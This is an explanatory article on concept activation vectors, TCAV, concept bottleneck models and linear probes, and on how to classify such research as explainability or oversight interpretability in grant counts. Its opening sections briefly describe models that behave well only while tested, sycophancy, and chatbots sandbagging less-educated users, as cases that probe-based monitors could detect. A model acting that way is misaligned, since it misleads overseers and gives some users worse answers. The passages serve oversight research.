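# Concept-based explanations and probes: how to classify research that sits between explainability and interpretability for AI oversight

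## What separates explainability from interpretability for oversight, and why does a grant's label matter?

An artificial neural network is a computer program, made up of layers, that learns a task from examples. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, as a list of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or the next word of a reply. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and it changes with every input. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model released by Meta, one layer's activation has 5,120 numbers.

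Anyone with a copy of the model can print these numbers, but making sense of them is much harder. Toner and Acharya (2022) make the same point about the weights in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, where they say that looking inside the "black box" is easy, but people find rows of figures that mean nothing to them.

One way to study a network's internals is to look for concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "deceptive", and that the network's activations may represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units for which no human word exists. The narrower sense fits the methods discussed here because someone has to choose the concept before searching for it.

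Three families of methods connect activations to concepts. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and a concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in that space, learned from examples, that separates inputs showing a concept from other inputs. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts, then computes its answer from them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property. None of these definitions specifies who will read the result, which makes the methods hard to label as explainability or interpretability.

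### Who wants to understand a model

A bank might use a neural network to score loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know why she was turned down and what she could change. The loan officer, who uses the system, wants to know whether to rely on its score. A regulator wants documents showing that the bank complies with the law. The developer wants to find out why the model does badly on, for example, self-employed applicants. An outside auditor wants to check whether the developer's assurances are true.

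Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have drawn up several lists of this kind. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a list of five: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and the deployers who put a system into service. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) has four groups and puts auditors and compliance officers together as "validators". These groups want different things, and what satisfies one can fail another. Regulators and auditors may demand rigorous, formal documentation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want.

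Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reduce the lists to two cultures. Explanations in the first culture are for lay users, customers and patients, who read them while the system is in use and need them to be simple. Explanations in the second are for developers, auditors and researchers, who can handle complexity and care most that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Biecek and Samek chose two archetypes because two are easy to remember, and they concede that many applications involve both to some extent.

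### Two purposes, and a muddle of words

Explainability research is meant to give users, affected people or regulators understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. Oversight interpretability research examines a model's internals so that developers, auditors or automated monitors can detect or correct dangerous behaviour in advanced AI.

The case for the second kind of work is that in ordinary testing, a tester sees only outputs and so cannot tell a safe model from one that detects the test and behaves well only until it ends. Barez and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for examining a model's internals. Another is that two models with identical outputs may compute them in different ways, one of them by a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

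Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, not the technique. A CAV that helps a doctor see why a model flagged a scan belongs to explainability, even though it comes from the model's internals. Work for developers doesn't always count as oversight either. A developer who wants to know why an ordinary image classifier gets a husky wrong is debugging, which has little to do with dangerous behaviour in advanced AI. Such work strictly fits neither definition, but anyone who sorts grants still has to assign it to a category.

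The wider literature also shows a difference of purpose. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations so that someone could be held accountable when a system failed, while the safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. Yet the two groups shared many tools, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, and counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. Both groups also used autoencoders, networks that re-express activations in a form that is easier to study, but the ethics papers used them to find bias and the safety papers used them to discover what concepts a model had learned.

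Researchers do not consistently use "explainability" and "interpretability" to name the two purposes. Zhong (2026), reviewing the terminology in *GFGE*, found that many authors use the words interchangeably and that those who separate them disagree about where the line runs. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work on explaining language systems, ten in industry and five in universities. Seven said that the terms were interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output, whatever goes on inside, and ten said that interpretability concerns the inner workings. At least two of the seven must therefore have also given explainability a meaning of its own. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how a whole field uses the terms, but they do suggest that a classifier should not rely on which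 word an abstract uses.

A count of safety research has to classify work by why it was done, but the more popular distinction between explainability and interpretability, outputs against inner workings, classifies it by what is studied. Toner and Acharya treat interpretability as one of three areas of AI safety and define it as the study of the inner workings of machine learning models. Yet they suggest that the EU's data protection law may help explain why European researchers published so much of it. Experts disagreed about whether the law's "right to explanation" applied to machine learning models at all, but the prospect of a legal obligation may have sped up European work on explaining AI decisions. Some of the research that Toner and Acharya count as safety may therefore have had a motive that belongs to explainability.

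Public funders mix the purposes too. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs a programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme's guide, *AI Forge* (2026), lists interpretability as the first of three research areas and defines it as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. Under that heading, DARPA asks for methods that let operators audit a model's internal mechanisms, automated explanations tailored to different user roles, and ways to trace failures without any access to the internals. The first request is close to oversight interpretability and the second is close to explainability. The third may well serve oversight, but it does not involve reading internals. In announcing the programme, NSF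 referred to AI that is "understandable to its operators", which could mean the people who use a system or the people who oversee it.

### One probe, two readers

A chatbot's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. Linear probes can detect in the model's activations which age group, gender, education level or social class the model has in effect assigned to the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) displayed these readings to users next to the chat.

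Suppose a safety team gets the same readings instead. Chen and colleagues mention two faults that can result from a model's internal representation of its user: sycophancy, in which the chatbot tells people what they are likely to want to hear, and "sandbagging", in which it gives worse answers to people who seem less educated. A team worried about sandbagging could log the education probe's readings over thousands of conversations and raise an alarm whenever answer quality fell along with the reading. The same probe on the same model, which counts as explainability when users see its readings, would then arguably count as oversight interpretability, at least if one agrees that quietly giving some people worse answers is dangerous behaviour.

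The researchers might apply for a grant before they have settled on either use, with an abstract that promises to make the internal representations of language models transparent "in support of trust and safety". A careful reader could classify the project as explainability because of the word "trust", as oversight interpretability because of "internal" and "safety", or as both. A grant is borderline when reasonable classifiers could choose any of these three options.

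### What a grant classifier has to go on

A grant classifier is a person, written rule or program that assigns research grants to categories. It usually has only a title and an abstract to work from, because these are easy to see in a funder's public database. Analysts for the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* read the titles and abstracts of 500 grants, and the report estimated that interpretability and explainability together received about 2% of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate. The analysts warned that this method could miss aims that appear only in the full application, and that many of their decisions were judgement calls. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's annotator also saw only titles and abstracts, in their case of papers. Toner and Acharya, who screened titles and abstracts too, found that deciding what belonged to interpretability was "far more of a judgment call"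 than deciding what belonged to robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

An abstract has room only for the method and a sentence or two about its benefits. The facts that would settle the classification (who will see the probe's output, which models the team will test it on, and what counts as success) are usually in the work plan. Applicants also have good reason to name more than one purpose. A team that answers DARPA's call can honestly promise both explanations for users and audits for overseers, because DARPA asked for both.

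Changes in official vocabulary also cause problems for programs that sort by keyword. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise existing grants. NSF is already rewriting its public pages. If the abstracts of new awards also use the new term, a search for the old term alone will miss some of the newer grants, and the change in wording will look like a fall in spending.

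### What the label changes

Governments, campaigners and researchers count grants to compare public spending on making AI safe with public spending on making it more capable. The label a grant receives can change that comparison even if the research stays the same.

A hypothetical agency spends $60 million on capability research, $6 million on work that everyone agrees is safety research, and $2 million on borderline grants. If the borderline grants count as oversight interpretability, and so as safety, the agency spends about 13 cents on safety for each dollar on capability (8/60). If they count as explainability, and the safety total excludes explainability, the figure is 10 cents (6/60). A classifier might also decide that a project mainly aims for a better-performing model that happens to be easier to interpret, and file it under capability. If all the borderline grants were filed that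 way, the figure would be a little under 10 cents (6/62).

According to NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, the foundation invests over $700 million a year in the field, so reclassifying one percent of that money would move over $7 million from one category to another.

Whether a grant is labelled interpretability or explainability affects a total only if the total includes one category and excludes the other, as a total for research on the dangers of advanced AI is likely to do. The Federation of American Scientists grouped the two together and counted both as "trustworthy AI", so changing a grant's label from one to the other would not have changed its total.

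People use these figures to argue about funding. After giving its estimate, the Federation recommended that NSF put more money into such work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the division between AI ethics and AI safety as partly a competition for resources, including funding. Counting every project with "interpretable" in its abstract can make research on dangerous behaviour look better supported than it is. Excluding every project that considers human users can exaggerate the shortage and hide work that an oversight team could already use.

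Explainability and oversight interpretability can overlap, and some grants belong to both, such as a project that shows probe readings to users and also sends them to a monitoring team. Classifying a grant as explainability doesn't imply that it is less valuable. Research that helps a patient contest a wrong diagnosis may well do more good than an unreliable deception monitor. Biecek and Samek argue that explanations for developers and auditors have had too little attention and that safe AI depends on them. That is a claim about the value of the research, and two people who accept it could still disagree about how to classify a particular grant.

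## How do concept activation vectors work, and what do they show?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method in which the user names a concept and gets back one number for a whole class. It works on a trained network without changing its weights. A saliency map, by contrast, can show that the pixels on a zebra's flank mattered to an image classifier, but not whether they mattered because of the stripes, the colour or the outline. Each map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to compare many maps and guess what they have in common.

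### From a folder of pictures to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures for comparison. The striped pictures need not include any zebras or come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.

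Each picture is now a point in activation space. A linear classifier is trained to separate the striped pictures from the random ones, as far as possible, with a flat boundary. The CAV is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Moving an activation in the arrow's direction raises the classifier's score for "striped".

The next step is to find out whether such a move would change the network's answer. Let f(x) be the activation that picture x produces at the chosen layer, h the calculation by which the rest of the network turns that activation into a score for "zebra", and v the CAV. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes, for that one picture, is the directional derivative:

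S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the layer outputs only three numbers, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1, 3). Then S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 3 = 0.4. S is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The largest entry in the gradient, 3, adds nothing because the CAV has no component in that direction.

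The TCAV score is the share of the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If 40 of 50 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a step towards the concept would raise the class score for almost every picture, and a score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a picture with a sensitivity of 0.4 adds as much as one with a sensitivity of 40.

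Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a set chosen at random, so a single score is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to allow for multiple tests. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) replaces 0.5 with the mean score of CAVs trained only on random pictures.

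In the 2018 experiments, the test rejected some high scores for "dotted" in the zebra class, which were presumably flukes. But it checks only whether a score reliably differs from 0.5, not by how much. If 500 runs averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be more than four standard errors from 0.5 and would pass, although the concept would hardly matter. A CAV that consistently captures the wrong concept would also pass.

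### Captioned pictures and eye scans

Explanations of an ordinary network are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case in which they could find out. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and made four training sets. In one set, every caption named the right object. In each of the other three, a random word replaced the caption in a fixed share of the pictures, up to all of them. They trained one network on each set, then tested all four on pictures without captions. A network should do well on this test if it had learned to recognise the objects, and badly if it had learned to read the captions.

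They then trained one CAV for the image and another for the caption, and compared the TCAV scores with this approximate truth. All four networks recognised cabs mostly from the image, and the image concept scored high. For cucumbers, the less reliable the captions had been in training, the better the network did without them and the higher the image concept scored. Saliency maps did much worse on the same networks. The 50 online workers who looked at them picked the more important concept about as often as they would have by guessing.

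This is the best evidence in the paper, because removing the captions actually changes the input and the scores matched the results. But a printed word and a photograph of a vegetable are easy concepts to tell apart, and four small caption experiments can't establish how well the method works on concepts that overlap.

In a harder, medical application, the network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade by looking for particular signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low score. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fitted a known fault, since the network often graded mild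 cases as moderate. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

The paper shows how a score might help people guess why a model overrates mild cases. But one doctor's reaction to one model is only anecdotal evidence, and the paper doesn't report that anyone then corrected the network.

### An explanation for non-experts, taken from inside the network

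Kim and colleagues list four goals for TCAV. The first is accessibility, which they define as "Requires little to no ML expertise of user". Their intended user is someone like the eye doctor, who can choose good examples of a concept without knowing what a gradient is. By that description, TCAV belongs to explainability.

Computing a TCAV score requires the activations at a hidden layer and the gradient from that layer to the output, so whoever runs the test needs the model itself or a developer willing to supply those numbers. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a later analysis of the method, describes CAVs as linear probing of a network's hidden layers. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability for AI safety, nonetheless treat concept-based approaches separately from both probing and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms.

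The 2018 paper also sketches a monitor. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues fooled a network into classifying random noise, and a slightly altered photograph of something else, as a zebra with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these fakes had a different distribution from those of real zebras. The paper suggests storing the usual scores for each class and raising an "alert" when the scores for a suspicious batch of images differ from them, though Kim and colleagues say this may not be enough for a real defence. It is probably not enough, because *Concept activation vectors* presents an adversarial attack on TCAV itself.

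A grant application for this work could honestly have stressed either explainability or interpretability. Kim's slides on the method, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, say that responsible use of machine learning requires that "our values are aligned" and "our knowledge is reflected", so a keyword search for alignment research might well find them. More recently, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) justified *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* by the needs of practitioners who must verify models, regulators who must assess safety and users who must decide how far to trust them.

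### Does the vector match its label?

The person who collects the examples for a CAV also names it. Pictures of cars usually include roads, so a classifier that separates these pictures from others can use either the car or the road.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how serious this is, using a common image network and 148 kinds of object. For example, they trained an ordinary CAV for "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then gathered horse-free pictures that the classifier had wrongly accepted, perhaps an empty field with hay in it. They trained a second CAV to pick out these false alarms, so its training included no horses.

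Across the 148 objects, the second kind of CAV still detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. The two kinds also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Researchers commonly use a classifier's accuracy to check its CAV, but these results suggest that accuracy is a poor check.

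Nicolson and colleagues showed how such a mix-up affects the TCAV score. They generated pictures of coloured, patterned shapes so that they knew exactly which concepts defined each class. In one version, only triangles could be red. The network learned to recognise striped triangles, a class that doesn't depend on colour, and correctly classified all 2,374 of them in the test set. It apparently didn't need colour to do this, but "red" still received a high TCAV score.

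Suppose that in the earlier example, the first number in the activation stands for "triangle" and the second for "red". A CAV for red alone would be (0, 1, 0), but because every red shape in the examples is also a triangle, the classifier may learn (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead. If the class score depends only on triangles, with a gradient of (2, 0, 0), the sensitivity to "red" is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, all of it due to triangles.

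A CAV depends on the comparison pictures as well as the examples of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tried to build CAVs for signs that dermatologists use. With random comparison pictures, the classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. With pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards cancer, and could have reassured a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs was meaningful.

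Defenders of the method can fairly reply that CAVs do capture something about their concepts and can be improved, and some of the evidence comes from the method's critics. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a "dog" CAV on all 1,000 classes that their network could recognise, 117 of them breeds of dog. The TCAV score was about 0.7 for the dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes, so the vector had captured something about dogs, even if it had captured other things too. They also found that a CAV improves when it is trained with outlines of the object, so that it learns from the car and not from the road, or when a feature gets the same weight wherever it appears in the picture. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts finished CAVs so that those of correlated concepts lie at right angles. Equal weighting works with the pictures the analyst already has, but the outlines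 have to be supplied, and separating correlated concepts requires the analyst to identify the other concept and have labels for it.

### Scores that change between runs and layers

Even with good examples, the TCAV score depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would change the conclusion from "stripes matter" to "no effect". They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the CAV itself falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and models that combine pictures with language. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew.

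This happens because only the sign of each picture's sensitivity counts. If the sensitivity for some pictures is almost zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, however many examples were used to train the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over many runs with a modest number of pictures each.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to change the rule. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

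smoothed score = average over the class of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is how much the sensitivity typically varies with the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A sensitivity of 0.4 counts as almost exactly 1 when τ is 0.1, but as 0.69 when τ is 0.8, because the evidence is weaker. On photographs of birds, a gentler setting of this formula gave steadier scores than averaging over repeated runs, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed. Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise putting all the examples into one CAV, the opposite of what Wenkmann and Garreau advise for the original score.

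Smoothing reduces noise, but a steady score can still come from a CAV that represents something other than the concept it is labelled with. For example, some features are more common in some bird species than in others, so a CAV for a feature may partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues built a second set of CAVs that compared birds only within a species, the scores sometimes differed considerably from those of the first set.

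The choice of layer can also reverse a conclusion. In the artificial pictures of Nicolson and colleagues, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although the classifiers at every layer were over 93% accurate. They measured agreement between layers with a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on the artificial pictures and 0.87 on ordinary photographs. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but the score was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%.

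Nicolson and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because each layer represents a different version of the concept, and a CAV at one layer will almost never have exactly the same effect as a CAV at another. They advise testing several layers and trusting a result more when the layers agree. That is sensible, but it takes more computing and doesn't resolve cases where the layers disagree. In the melanoma network, for example, a ruler in the photograph seemed to favour a cancer diagnosis at one layer and to count against it at another, with almost equal accuracy at both.

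### How far a gradient can show cause

The directional derivative describes a narrow kind of cause and effect, namely that a small change to this activation in this direction would raise the class score. People usually want to know something else, such as whether the network would still classify the image as a zebra if the stripes were removed.

A concept can have a TCAV score of 0 even when the network relies on it entirely. Imagine a network whose zebra score equals the strength of the stripes, up to a maximum of 1. For an animal with a stripe strength of 3, slightly stronger or weaker stripes don't change the zebra score, so the sensitivity is 0. If every zebra in the test set is like this, the TCAV score is also 0. The red triangles are the reverse case, a high TCAV score for a concept that the network probably doesn't use. Nudging an activation may also produce one that no real picture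 could.

Schnoor and colleagues note that agreement with their reference CAVs doesn't by itself establish that a vector captures a causal change in the concept. Stronger evidence comes from changing the concept in the input and watching the output, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the captions. The gradient agreed with the real change, which is a reason to take TCAV scores seriously as clues. For a claim with consequences, such as that a diagnostic model ignores rulers, the direct test is worth doing wherever possible.

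### Where the method stands

Researchers still use CAVs regularly, but many now compute them more simply than in 2018. Instead of training a classifier, they subtract the average activation of the comparison pictures from the average activation of the concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an estimate that this is about 46 times faster, and in their own tests it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. It doesn't seem to solve the problem of spurious correlations, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that such vectors looked much the same as those from ordinary classifiers.

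*ConEx* (2026) uses the simpler method to draw saliency maps for named concepts. This addresses a long-standing criticism that saliency maps show which parts of an input matter to a network but not what it detects there. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies CAVs to debugging by using the suspected shortcut as the concept, so a high score suggests that the model relies on something it shouldn't.

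Researchers also use concept activation vectors without calculating a TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau describe work in which researchers add a concept vector to a language model's activations, or subtract it, to shift traits such as honesty. The purpose is very different from explaining a retinal scan to a doctor, but the vector comes from the same kind of calculation.

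## How do concept bottleneck models work, and are their stated reasons the real ones?

CAVs work only if a network has learned the concept the analyst is looking for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by teaching the network the concepts from the start. In their model for grading knee X-rays, the concepts are signs that a specialist would look for, such as bone spurs. A radiologist can read the model's predictions of these signs, change one that looks wrong and get a new grade.

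### From X-ray to concepts to grade

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, turns the input x into a list of numbers, one per concept. The label predictor, f, turns that list into the answer:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The list ĉ is the bottleneck, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through it. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it outputs one number per concept, and penalise the network in training when those numbers differ from the true concepts. Each training example therefore needs concept labels, c, as well as the right answer, y.

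There are three ways to train the two parts. Below, L_C is the error in the concepts, L_Y is the error in the answer, and the sums run over the training examples.

- Independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: g learns as above, and f then minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, so f receives g's mistaken predictions only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to those mistakes. Joint training also lets g change its concept predictions to improve the final answer, and λ sets how heavily concept errors are penalized. With λ close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" could mean anything.

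Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, and identified birds from 200 species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee figures are root mean square errors, roughly the typical error in grades.

| Training | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
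| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by two to seven percentage points. It also made the models rely less on the background as a shortcut for identifying birds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%.

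### Correcting one concept

Suppose a knee model has only three concepts, each between 0 and 1, and a linear label predictor:

grade = 0.1 + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.9 × spur + 0.3 × calcification

For one patient the model predicts 0.5 for narrowing, 0.8 for a spur and 0 for calcification, so the grade is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.42. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets it to 0. The grade changes by the weight times the correction, 0.9 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.72, and falls to 0.70. She can also explain to the patient that the model would have given a much milder grade without the apparent spur. That explanation describes only how the model behaves, and removing a real spur from a knee might do nothing for the arthritis.

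Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels, so no doctor had to notice the mistakes. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten were replaced, presumably because its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. On birds, accuracy rose little until several groups of attributes were corrected, and the results were optimistic because all birds of a species were labeled as if they looked alike.

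One knee model got slightly worse when its concept predictions were corrected. It was a joint model with λ set to 0.01, so those predictions had drifted away from the labels. Koh and colleagues treated this as a warning about training, but later work found a more general problem behind it.

### How extra information gets through

A predicted concept is usually a number such as 0.6, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. In the three-concept model, suppose that healthy cartilage matters to the grade but is not on the list. Joint training might then teach g to output 0.6 instead of 1 for a spur whenever the cartilage looks healthy. Researchers call this concept leakage. The displayed reason would be "probably a spur", even though the cartilage is part of the real reason for the grade. A radiologist who sees the spur and correctly changes 0.6 to 1 would raise the grade by 0.36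 and erase the information about the cartilage.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training knee models with a single concept each and comparing them with a label predictor given the true value of that concept. A model that passed on only the concept should not do much better than this predictor. But with the tenth concept alone, the joint model had an error of 0.44, against 0.80 for the predictor. The joint models did better than the predictor on all ten concepts, while the independent and sequential models stayed fairly close to it. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

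Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that even separate training can leak information. They took pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They then trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both is no for every remaining picture, so the concepts contain no information about whether a digit is odd. Next, they froze the concept predictor and trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the predictor's two probabilities. The second network was 69% accurate, while guessing would give 50%.

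The probabilities are informative because they depend on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two pictures can both clearly not be a 4, yet one can look much more like a 4 than the other, and the second network learned to use that difference. A person reading the bottleneck would see two concepts, both almost certainly absent, given as the reasons for calling a digit odd, but these cannot be the real reasons.

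*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. In the digit experiment, leakage was 19 percentage points. The measure catches only some cases, since a model may leak and still score below that maximum.

### Repairs, and a defence of leaking

One remedy is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. This removes the fine differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about simple pictures. They also tried adding an unlabelled number to the bottleneck to hold any concept missing from the list, but this did not work reliably because the missing concept often ended up elsewhere. When they removed correlations between the concepts, each one still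 carried information about the others.

A low leakage score can also be misleading, because the concepts may not be what produced the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in an energy-based model, which scores how well a label and a set of concepts fit together. Leakage was low because this model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

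Concept embedding models go the other way and give each concept more room. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, describe how they work. For every concept, the network produces one list of numbers for "present", ĉ⁺, and another for "absent", ĉ⁻, and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

ĉ = p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻

If p is 0.8, ĉ⁺ is (2, 1) and ĉ⁻ is (0, 3), the label predictor receives (1.6, 1.4). If an expert confirms the concept, it receives (2, 1) instead. Since both lists depend on the input, they can hold details that remain after the correction. Hill and colleagues recovered finer concepts from them. A model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may have separate patterns for onions and carrots. In *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as a plain CBM, though that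 comparison rests on a single training run.

Researchers now disagree about whether this is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that excludes all other information will be too inaccurate to use. When he cut the bird attributes to 22, an independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers beside the concepts identified 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about as well as the first and still improved when they were corrected. For each species, about four of its five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the independent CBM. It was trained with an extra penalty for wrong answers given when all the concepts have their true values. Without that penalty, the overlap fell to two of the five.

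This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections, but weaker evidence about explanations. If the extra numbers raise accuracy by about 26 points, they must determine the answer in many cases, and the person reading the concepts can't tell which. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list would explain no more and be wrong more often, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That seems right for a birdwatcher, but it is less reassuring for someone checking whether a model relied on something it shouldn't have.

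*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, qualifies the claim about corrections. In practice, a user will correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty and 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a new penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even without the new penalty, the average damage at the worst point was small. However, the paper also proves that the damage can be arbitrarily large, however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless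 leakage.

### Concepts that nobody wrote down first

Labelling every training picture with a hundred attributes takes a lot of work, so many recent projects ask a language model to propose the concepts. The suggested concepts can be odd. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" among those proposed for photographs of skin lesions. When they replaced the concepts in one such system with random words, it still matched the ordinary network's accuracy, using only one or two "concepts" per decision. The system had looked for each concept only in pictures of the species that concept was supposed to describe, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species.

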